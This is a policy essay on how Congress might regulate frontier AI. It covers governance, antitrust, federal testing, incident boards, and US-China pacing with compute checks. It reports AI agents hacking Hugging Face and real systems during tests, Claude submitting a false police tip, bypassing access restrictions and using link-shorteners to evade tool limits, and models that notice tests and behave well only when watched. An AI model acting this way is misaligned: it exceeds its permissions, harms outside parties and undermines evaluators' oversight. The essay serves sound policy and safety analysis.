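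Other sceptics doubt that extinction is practical. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, examines nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. Humans are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet, so killing all of them by any of these means would be extremely hard. An AI would need to have extinction as its goal, gain control of important physical systems, deceive people for long enough, and keep itself running with no humans to maintain it. The July agents showed some ability to deceive, though only against an automated scorer, and nothing like the other three. The RAND researchers did not conclude that extinction was impossible.

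These are good reasons not to treat "10%" as a measurement, but much weaker reasons to do nothing, because an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high. Hubinger has seen a good deal of evidence about frontier models that outsiders haven't. He also works in a field that people joined because they were worried.

Congress doesn't have to settle whether AI could cause human extinction to act on much of what the coalition asked. In its letter, the coalition warned about finance, infrastructure and national security. AI agents that can break into one company's computing clusters in under a day could plausibly get into a bank or a power company. That danger is serious enough to justify government testing and public investigations of accidents.

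Brown's word "existential" is much stronger than the narrower warning. The danger of permanently losing human control would justify the coalition's most ambitious request, for countries to coordinate the pace of AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence. A senator who accepts only the narrower warning has much less reason to support that request.

### From danger to a federal law

Even if all four premises are true, a sceptic can say that they show only that someone should watch the companies. The government might do it badly, because its testers could know less than the people they oversee, and a law could lock in today's testing methods just as the models outgrow them. An alternative is to let injured parties sue and leave the companies to work out how to avoid being sued.

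The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares lawsuits with regulation. Lawsuits work well when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, as AI companies certainly do. They work badly when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, or when the company could avoid being sued. No company could pay for the collapse of a financial system, and in July, Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI identified itself. By Shavell's criteria, courts are suited to handling ordinary AI accidents, but very large or untraceable ones call for rules set in advance.

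The coalition wanted those rules to make companies develop AI "at an intentional pace" and build in "safety and transparency by design", according to the Minnesota Attorney General. A law with those aims could easily be a bad one, but every safety regulator carries the risk that the government will get it wrong, and few people would abolish the regulators for medicines and aircraft.

### Safety decisions free of profit pressure

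The coalition demanded that safety decisions be free of profit pressure. Two of the signers had tried to arrange this at OpenAI a year earlier.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all tasks, benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The campaign Not For Private Gain, which opposed the plan, points out that the separate nonprofit would have had no explicit connection to AI safety. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case were all of humanity. This gave Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, unusual leverage. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had it too, because he supervises charities that operate in his state.

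After pressure from both, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge. It turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also pursue a stated public purpose. Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object in October 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists her conditions, and the agreement that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed with OpenAI has similar ones. The main terms on safety were:

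- **The mission comes first.** On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
- **The nonprofit picks the directors.** It alone appoints the company's board, and it can remove members.
- **A safety committee can say no.** The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The California agreement also gives it an effective right of approval over the company's safety actions.
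- **The committee's chair stands apart.** The chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings and receives its safety information.
- **The attorneys general stay informed.** Senior company officials must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and OpenAI must warn both states of important changes in governance.

On paper, this is close to what the coalition later asked of Congress. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The boards also overlapped heavily. OpenAI had a year to find a second nonprofit director, besides Kolter, who didn't sit on both boards, and the breach happened before that deadline.

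The breach exposed a different weakness. The committee's best-defined power is to stop a release, but no release was under way in July. Its authority also covers model development, so it could presumably have stopped the tests. But the early warnings went to on-call staff and incident responders, and the tests resumed. A committee of part-time directors can't stop tests that it hears about weeks later. OpenAI did put the later review of the breach under the committee's oversight, Connecticut Daily Intel reports, but the agents' intrusion was long over by then.

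There is also little evidence that profit was the problem. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone restarted the tests to make money. The staff seem to have misjudged what they were looking at, and people at a charity or a government laboratory could have made the same mistake. Removing the board's profit motive would not have helped much unless someone had also written down which alerts stop a test and given a person on duty the authority to stop it.

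The conditions may still help the states hold OpenAI to its promises. In the autumn, Delaware served an investigative subpoena on the company over the breach (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California's lawsuit, however, relies on the state's law against unfair and unlawful business practices rather than on the 2025 agreement. Jennings and Bonta, the two officials with the most experience of negotiating safety terms with an AI company, both signed the September letter, so they wanted a federal law as well. One reason is that their leverage came from OpenAI's origins as a charity, and Google and Meta were never charities.

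### Competition and agreeing to slow down

If the race between companies makes them careless, the simplest remedy is for them to agree to slow down together. The main legal obstacle is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

Good intentions are not much of a defense in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety in that trade, because Congress had decided in favor of competition and any exception had to come from Congress.

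A company may still slow down on its own, share information about security flaws, or join its rivals in lobbying for a law that slows all of them. Other cases are less clear. OpenAI's charter, which both attorneys general wrote into their 2025 terms, contained a promise to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project was safety-conscious and close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could probably stop lawfully on its own, but negotiating the terms with the other company would raise harder legal questions.

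The coalition's letter asked for both a controlled pace of AI development and safeguards against anticompetitive behavior. These demands conflict only if the companies set the pace. If a federal agency sets it, companies that comply are obeying the law, and there is no private agreement to prosecute. Congress could also permit some agreements under supervision. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for emergencies, and it gives participants a defense against competition claims. The Trump administration used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

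An antitrust exemption for AI would need tight limits, because the largest developers would benefit most from a badly drafted one. They could agree to hold back models in the name of safety while keeping prices up, or write technical standards that only they could meet. Congress could let them discuss dangerous capabilities and when to halt training, forbid them to discuss prices and customers, and require government lawyers to attend.

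## Federal safety testing and public investigation of incidents

A rule about when to halt training is of little use unless someone can tell how dangerous a model is. The coalition wanted the federal government to oversee safety testing and publicly investigate incidents. Federal oversight of testing could take at least four forms.

### Four kinds of oversight

| Design | Who tests | Who decides on release | What happens if the model does badly |
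|---|---|---|---|
| Published self-testing | The company | The company | The company follows its own policy. The government can punish it only for hiding or faking results. |
| Mandatory audits | An outside firm, usually at the company's expense | The company | The auditor reports the failure, and customers, regulators and courts can act on the report. |
| Government testing | A public agency | The company | The agency warns the company, and perhaps the public. |
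| Licensing | The company, the agency or both | The agency | The company can't release the model until it fixes the problem or wins an appeal. |

The most important difference is who decides on release, and that doesn't have to be whoever runs the tests. Drug companies run their own clinical trials, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether they may sell the drug. A government agency can also run excellent tests without having any say over release.

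Keith Ellison's line about aircraft and aspirin refers to two products that are regulated differently. A new airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most aspirin is sold without individual approval, because makers only have to comply with a standard the FDA has published. Certification doesn't guarantee safety. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

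### What the federal government does now

The federal government's main AI tester is a small office in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

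The center works through agreements with the companies. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then the center's parent body. Older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Meta, whose agents the coalition also complained about, was not among the five companies.

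Under these agreements, the center's staff can examine a model before and after release. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, and some of the work takes place in classified settings. By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models the public had never seen. NIST says the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements". The center can tell a company that a model is dangerous, but the company can still launch it.

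Under the White House's 2 June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, officials develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give federal agencies access to such a model for 30 days before wider release. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the order expressly does not authorize any new mandatory licensing or pre-clearance.

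Breaking Defense (2026) notes that developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessments. But a company could probably still avoid scrutiny before launch by refusing to give the agency its model.

In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described the center as tiny, with no permanent leader, and said that it had stopped publishing its research. PBS News reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration finalized the rules for voluntary testing in August but had not released them when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) came out in September.

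The United States therefore has a weak form of government testing. Officials see only the models that companies agree to show them, the companies decide what to release, and the public mostly does not learn the results or the rules.

### One model under each design

On 1 December the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, announced that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network, called Zero Energy, belongs to an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier networks, the testers planted no weakness for the models to find,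 so the models had to discover their own way in.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished. An infrastructure fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the Hugging Face breach, failed in every run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

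Some of the conditions made this easier than a real attack. The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, according to AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models access to more internal systems than the testers intended, though no login credentials. In effect, they started as intruders already inside the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in. The models had no internet access. The result is good evidence that a model can work its way through a well-built network that nobody is monitoring, but much weaker evidence about what a customer could do with the public version.

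The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model on 17 November, four days after testing ended, which left barely enough time to act on the result.

Under published self-testing, only OpenAI could have filled that role, through its managers or the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's own rules did cover the danger. According to OpenAI, a model can reach its "Critical" threshold by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra in that category and released it with tighter safeguards, while reserving a more permissive version for approved security users.

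Mandatory audits would have changed little unless the law made a clean report a condition of release. Some firms can already do this work. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, describes setting the model to attack real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. An auditor with figures like these could have refused to vouch for OpenAI's safeguards. That would have alarmed customers and helped anyone who later sued, but OpenAI would still have decided whether to release the model.

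The British government did roughly this kind of safety testing on OpenAI's model. OpenAI launched the model four days after the testing ended, and the results became public two weeks later. An American agency with the same role could have warned the company earlier or more forcefully, but it couldn't have stopped the launch.

Only a licensing agency could have blocked the release, and it isn't obvious that it should have. The institute tested the model with its safeguards off, but OpenAI planned to release it with them on. The agency would have needed a second set of tests to find out whether determined users could get around the safeguards. If the safeguards held, it might well have granted a license on much the same conditions that OpenAI chose. But OpenAI would have had to convince the agency before releasing the model, and couldn't have quietly dropped the conditions when a rival launched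 something better.

### Can benchmarks be consistent?

The coalition wanted what the Illinois Attorney General called "consistent performance benchmarks". If that means giving every company's models the same test, it is feasible and overdue. The British institute has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so the results don't show whether Anthropic's or Google's would do better. NIST took a step in this direction in July with a platform that uses its own data to grade models in selected areas, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. A fair comparison must also set how long each model can keep trying. The institute concedes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have completed Zero Energy with more time, a bigger computing budget or different instructions.

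Keeping a test consistent over time is much harder. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's earlier, easier network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model averaged 16 of the 32 steps, the institute found. Seven months later, two models beat the much harder replacement the first time anyone used it. Commercial testers have had the same experience. David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said his company's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*).

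METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, that length doubles about every 3.6 months. If hacking ability grew at the same rate, models could complete hacking tasks 2.6 times as long after the five months it takes to build another Zero Energy, ten times as long after a year, and a hundred times as long after the two years that a federal rule can easily take.

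A benchmark written into a statute could be obsolete before the statute took effect. Congress would do better to specify who sets the tests and how often they must replace them, and to require every covered developer to undergo the current version. Testers could keep running the old tests alongside the new ones for continuity, but scores from different years would still not be fully comparable. A law that tied penalties to a fixed score would soon penalize the wrong companies or none.

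Models may also detect that they are being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra did this more often than its predecessor. How much this matters depends on what the test measures. A model can't fake breaking into a network, so success on Zero Energy is solid evidence of ability. Failure is weaker evidence of inability, because a model might not use its full ability. Tests of conduct are the most vulnerable, since a model can behave well just for the test. Regulators can therefore trust a result that shows danger more than one that shows safety. This complicates licensing in particular, because applicants have to show that their products are safe.

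Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, so the systems it attacked were real.

### Models that nobody has released

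If the law applied only at release, none of the four designs would have covered the July agents, because OpenAI was still testing them. Anthropic's four cases also happened during tests.

More testing could make such accidents more common, because a hacking test involves removing a model's safeguards and telling it to attack something. Accidents can happen in government tests too. The British institute reported unsanctioned behavior by an agent during its testing of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it would assess that incident separately.

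The law would therefore have to cover how developers handle powerful models before release. There is a precedent in biology, where the Federal Select Agent Program requires American laboratories to register before possessing certain dangerous germs and toxins, such as anthrax, whether or not they plan to sell anything. A similar program for AI could require anyone running a hacking test on a frontier model to check the network for routes to the internet, watch the agents as they run, and put a named person in charge of stopping the test. OpenAI would have had to follow those rules when it let the tests continue in June and when it restarted them in July. Of the changes Congress could make to testing, this one is the most closely connected to what went wrong.

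### Investigating accidents like plane crashes

Even good testing rules won't prevent every accident, so the coalition also asked for a uniform, government-led response with public findings. The United States already does this for transport through the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other serious accidents. Four features of its work would matter for AI.

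The National Transportation Safety Board began in 1967 with ties to the Department of Transportation. Congress made it fully independent in 1974 because the department's own rules or air traffic controllers may contribute to the crashes the board investigates. The Senate confirms the board's five members, and no more than three may belong to one party.

Investigators can take the flight recorders and subpoena documents and witnesses. They let the airline and the manufacturer help because those companies know the aircraft best, but they exclude lawyers and insurers, and the board writes the conclusions.

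The board publishes the evidence, the probable cause and its recommendations. It can't force anyone to follow the recommendations; regulators such as the FAA decide whether to require them.

The board looks for causes and doesn't decide who is liable. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so that companies and crews have less reason to withhold information from investigators.

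OpenAI set the period that METR could review, whereas a public board could have chosen to review May as well as July.

Anthropic's experience also shows why outside requests for evidence matter, even when nobody suspects a cover-up. The company first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and reported three break-ins. That search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered the gap only in August, because it was gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization, and found a fourth break-in that dated from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

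The federal government has tried a similar approach to hacking. President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order, and in 2024 it published a scathing report on the security failures at Microsoft that had let Chinese hackers into US officials' email. The board had no subpoena power, and in January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion at American phone companies. Congress would need to write an AI board's powers and independence into law. Even that would not fully protect the board, since Trump dismissed the vice chair of the NTSB, a statutory agency, later that year.

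The coalition's list doesn't mention a no-blame rule, and its members may not want one, because attorneys general regularly sue companies and California is already suing OpenAI. No-blame investigations and lawsuits can coexist, as they do after plane crashes, provided the states build their cases from the underlying facts and their own subpoenas instead of the board's conclusions. States that accepted this limit would probably learn more about incidents, and sooner.

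### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, five days after Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents, Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site, where Claude filled out a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site's records listed the tip as spam, and it never reached the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

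CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip, closer to three months than to the two months the police complained of.

Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company had found Claude submitting sensitive forms when it shouldn't have, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassing restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits on its web tool. Anthropic attributed most of this to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task. It called the real-world impact minimal, notified every agency involved and briefed the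 White House. It did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Anthropic disclosed more than the law required, but it chose which cases to describe, how much detail to give, and how serious to call them. An independent board would make those decisions instead.

A federal body that investigates AI incidents wouldn't send a team to Philadelphia over one spam submission. Aviation has a cheaper system for events like this, in which pilots and controllers report near misses confidentially to a NASA program and the FAA usually waives penalties for honest mistakes. A similar program for AI could have examined why the model was able to submit live forms on pages that nobody had vetted, and how many other forms it had submitted. It could also have found out whether other developers were generating tasks in the same way, which Anthropic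 could not have discovered on its own.

State laws that set reporting deadlines would only partly help in a case like this one. If the deadline is counted from when a company discovers an incident, a company does not miss it by being slow to notice. A board's recommendations on what to log and how often to check the logs would address slow detection directly.

### Cost, secrecy and expertise

Critics can object that federal testing is expensive. A dozen runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price cost only about $2,000 in computing, but skilled people cost more, and they needed five months to build a test that two models beat on first use. Waiting for approval also costs money, and some security teams would have to wait for a better model they want to use to find holes in their own networks. These costs would be highest under a licensing system with no deadline. Congress could limit them by covering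 only frontier models and giving the agency a fixed time to decide, and it could charge developers fees, as the FDA does with drug companies. Investigations are even cheaper, since the whole NTSB runs on roughly $140 million a year.

A more serious objection is that a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same. Anthropic had a similar reason for withholding names. But the British institute published its success rates, its costs and its own setup error, and legislators can learn a good deal about the danger from such figures while attackers gain very little. The United States is currently too secretive. Its benchmarks are classified, its framework is unpublished and its testing center has gone quiet. A company could do badly on every federal test and launch anyway without the public knowing. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards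 Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the country shouldn't accept high-stakes AI on "institutional faith" alone. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a summary of every result by a set date, and the technical details once the people affected have fixed the flaws.

The objection about expertise is the hardest to answer, at least for now. The companies know their own models best and can outbid the government for staff. The American center is tiny, has no permanent head, and can't yet supervise OpenAI. Britain's experience suggests that a government can build a capable testing body if it pays for one, although even that body misconfigured its hardest test. If the American center could refuse licenses before it had the staff to judge applications, it would either approve them without proper review or cause long delays. Mandatory audits look like the better first step,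 because firms such as Irregular already employ the specialists. The government should choose the auditor, though, so that a developer can't pick a lenient one.

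## International agreement on the pace of AI and on superintelligence

Auditors working under an American law could inspect only the developers that American courts can reach. For the rest of the world, the coalition wanted "international cooperation to pace AI advancement and prevent the development of harmful superintelligence", as the Illinois Attorney General put it. Brown's office used milder wording in the opening of its release, asking for international cooperation to ensure that AI development is safe. Governments could cooperate on safety without slowing development.

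### What "pacing" and "harmful" could mean

An agreement between countries could take several forms. Suppose the largest training run so far used 100 units of computing, and without restrictions companies would increase that to 400 next year and 1,600 the year after.

*Pacing* lets development continue at a controlled speed, so governments might allow 200 units next year and 400 the year after. A *pause* holds everyone at the current 100 until a set date or event. A *ban* forbids some kind of system with no end date. A *shared safety standard* lets companies train models of any size, as fast as they like, if the models pass the agreed tests.

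On 3 September, five legislators behind the frontier AI laws of New York, Illinois and California called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026) wanted AI companies to work together until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race to build more capable systems. If safety research stalled, this pacing would become a pause. The legislators addressed the companies because they expected governments to be too slow, but they didn't want the framework to replace legislation.

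The coalition asked for AI development in general to be paced and for "harmful" superintelligence to be prevented. If "harmful" describes all superintelligence, as "deadly" describes all nerve gas in the phrase "deadly nerve gas", the coalition wants a ban, and a regulator only has to decide whether a system is superintelligent. If it describes only some superintelligence, the regulator also has to judge whether the system is safe.

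On that narrower reading, a lot depends on who has the burden of proof. If the government must prove that a planned system would be harmful, companies can go ahead whenever the evidence is unclear, as it usually will be before the system exists. If the company must prove safety, the rule is effectively a ban for now, because according to Hubinger nobody yet has a plan for aligning such a system.

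### Who can make the agreement

The coalition sent this request to Congress, but the president conducts talks with foreign governments, including China. Congress can urge a reluctant president to seek a deal but can't make him do so.

The president also has limited power to act alone. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. He can sign executive agreements without the Senate, but a promise to China doesn't automatically bind OpenAI or Google. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the president could not turn an international obligation into domestic law on his own, so a cap on training runs would almost certainly need a statute.

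Congress has a good deal of influence over an international agreement on AI. It can pay for research on how to check compliance, authorize foreign inspectors to visit American data centers, and control exports of AI chips. It can also set conditions in advance, as it did in the Atomic Energy Act. Under that law, an agreement to share civilian nuclear technology has to meet certain standards, and Congress gets time to reject it.

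Congress has shaped limits on nuclear testing against the wishes of two presidents. In 1992 it attached a nine-month halt in American nuclear tests to a spending bill. The same law banned tests after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. President George H. W. Bush opposed the halt but signed the bill. President Clinton supported a 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the Senate voted it down in 1999.

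States can do much less. The Constitution bars them from making treaties and requires Congress's consent for any "agreement or compact" with a foreign power. Courts tolerate some modest arrangements, and in 2020 a federal judge let California keep its carbon market linked to Quebec's. But in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law against buying from companies that did business with Burma, because it interfered with federal policy. Brown could probably exchange information about AI accidents with a foreign regulator, but he couldn't agree to limit Washington's companies in return for China limiting its own.

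### The talks between Trump and Xi

The coalition dated its letter the day Chinese President Xi Jinping began a state visit to the United States and released it the day he met Trump at the White House. At that meeting, Xi urged safeguards on AI and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

Both governments were initially hostile to restricting AI. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump had called fears of an existential threat a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and China's leaders and state-backed media had accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States. The visit still produced two agreements on AI. The governments would hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next round due by the end of November, and set up a communication channel for incidents.

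The published U.S. and Chinese accounts nearly match, except in what they call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's State Council wrote "AI". The difference could matter later, because in Trump's usage a promise to prevent harmful superintelligence would cover any harmful AI, however weak.

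China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The two governments didn't mention the speed of development, inspections or limits on training in the AI passages they published.

The incident channel is the more practical of the two. ChinaTechNews mentions that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal in June. If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have taken the intrusion for an American cyberattack, and a quick call could have corrected them. But Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. The Americans would also have to know about the incident, and in July nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face for about a week.

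Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) nevertheless reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails". Trump said the two had discussed superintelligence but hadn't gone into a definition, and the way he uses the term makes it hard to tell what they discussed.

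The most specific result came out a day later, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). He ranked it among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. But Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how it would work. The word "involved" would cover both an officer who approves each strike and one who switches on a weapon that then picks its own targets.

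In 2024, President Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in writing. The new understanding covers far more, but it was described in a television interview, which makes it much easier to disown. It also concerns how armies use AI, whereas the coalition was worried about how companies develop it.

### Would a limit hand the lead to China?

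The main objection to slowing down is that China wouldn't. In steps:

1. A limit passed by Congress would slow American developers and leave Chinese ones alone.
2. Chinese developers are close enough behind to take the lead.
3. They would keep up their speed while the Americans slowed down.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the danger the limit reduces.

Congress could keep Chinese models off the American market or restrict the chips that Chinese companies buy, but it couldn't stop a laboratory in Beijing from training a model on chips it already has. The objection is therefore right that a purely American limit would constrain American companies more than Chinese ones.

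How soon China could take the lead depends on how far behind it is. Outsiders can't measure the gap exactly, because developers in either country may have stronger models than the ones they release. OpenAI, for example, never meant to release the prototype behind most of the July attack.

If the United States had a six-month lead and American developers went at half their present speed while Chinese developers didn't slow down, the lead would shrink by half a month every month and be gone in a year. A two-year lead would last only four years. For someone who cares above all about staying ahead, a lasting slowdown by the United States alone would be safe only if the lead were very long.

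The claim that China would keep developing AI at the same speed is weaker. Following is easier than leading because a follower can read the leader's research and train on its models' output. If the Americans slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. They are also short of advanced chips, and the United States tightened its export limits again just before the Shenzhen meeting, BigGo Finance reported. These limits delay Chinese developers, but they also make it harder to persuade Beijing that a joint slowdown isn't another way of holding China back.

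Whether a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger from AI depends on what that danger is. An AI system beyond anyone's control would also threaten the country that built it, so the U.S. and Chinese governments share an interest in avoiding one. A made-up example shows when that interest is strong enough to make a joint slowdown better than a race. Suppose each government values winning the race at 100 points, a joint slowdown at 60, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −1,000, and that any race has a probability *p* of ending in catastrophe, whoever is ahead.

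If China holds back, racing is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* to the United States. Once *p* is above about 3.6%, that is less than the 60 it gets by holding back too. But if China races, holding back turns an even chance of winning into a certain loss without reducing the risk of catastrophe, so the United States should race as well. The same reasoning applies to China. Two governments that both want the slowdown could therefore still end up racing because neither trusts the other.

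Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% and the researchers' median of 5% are both well above 3.6%. A president who thinks the danger is a conspiracy in effect puts *p* at about zero, which makes racing the better choice for him whatever China does. So the disagreement about China is largely a disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

Amodei takes both the danger of AI and the rivalry with China seriously. The coalition quoted him as writing that international coordination on AI development "will require government support", Connecticut Daily Intel reported. According to ChinaTechNews, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues that stricter regulation of frontier AI would need cooperation between the United States and China, and also that China should be actively prevented from becoming the dominant AI power. The coalition's quotation mentions only cooperation. The two positions are consistent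 because an equal slowdown would roughly preserve the American lead, but Chinese officials may be slow to accept such a slowdown from him for the same reason.

Congress could address the objection with a cap on training runs that takes effect only when the president certifies that China has adopted a comparable one, and that lapses if China breaks its own, much as the 1992 law would have let American nuclear tests resume. American developers would then never be bound alone. But China could block the cap by doing nothing, so Congress shouldn't make every safety measure depend on China's agreement. Checking a test network for routes to the internet, for example, takes a company days at most and is worth doing whatever China does.

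### Checking that nobody cheats

A conditional cap depends on each country being able to check that the other is complying. Inspectors can't measure superintelligence directly or count ideas, so most proposals would have them measure computing power. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of calculations, which require chips, buildings and electricity.

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second during training. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 100,000 of these chips about a month and draw around 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can spot a site that large. Someone trying to do the same run in secret on 1,000 chips would need about eight years. But 1,000 chips, which would fit in an ordinary building, could finish a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a month.

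High caps are therefore much easier to police than low ones, but they don't stay useful for long. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>24</sup> in about four and a half years.

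*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the strictest detailed proposal, sets low thresholds for this reason. It was drafted by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, require monitoring of runs down to 10<sup>22</sup>, and make owners register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. The training limit would have outlawed DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company trained in 2024 on 2,048 chips in under two months. Enforcing the agreement would mean searching worldwide for clusters the size of a few filing cabinets.

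Checking a data center that inspectors know about is easier. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's declared records. Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of the chips. If a forbidden run used 10% of the chips in a building, a sample of 50 would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them. If it used 1%, a sample of about 300 would have a 95% chance.

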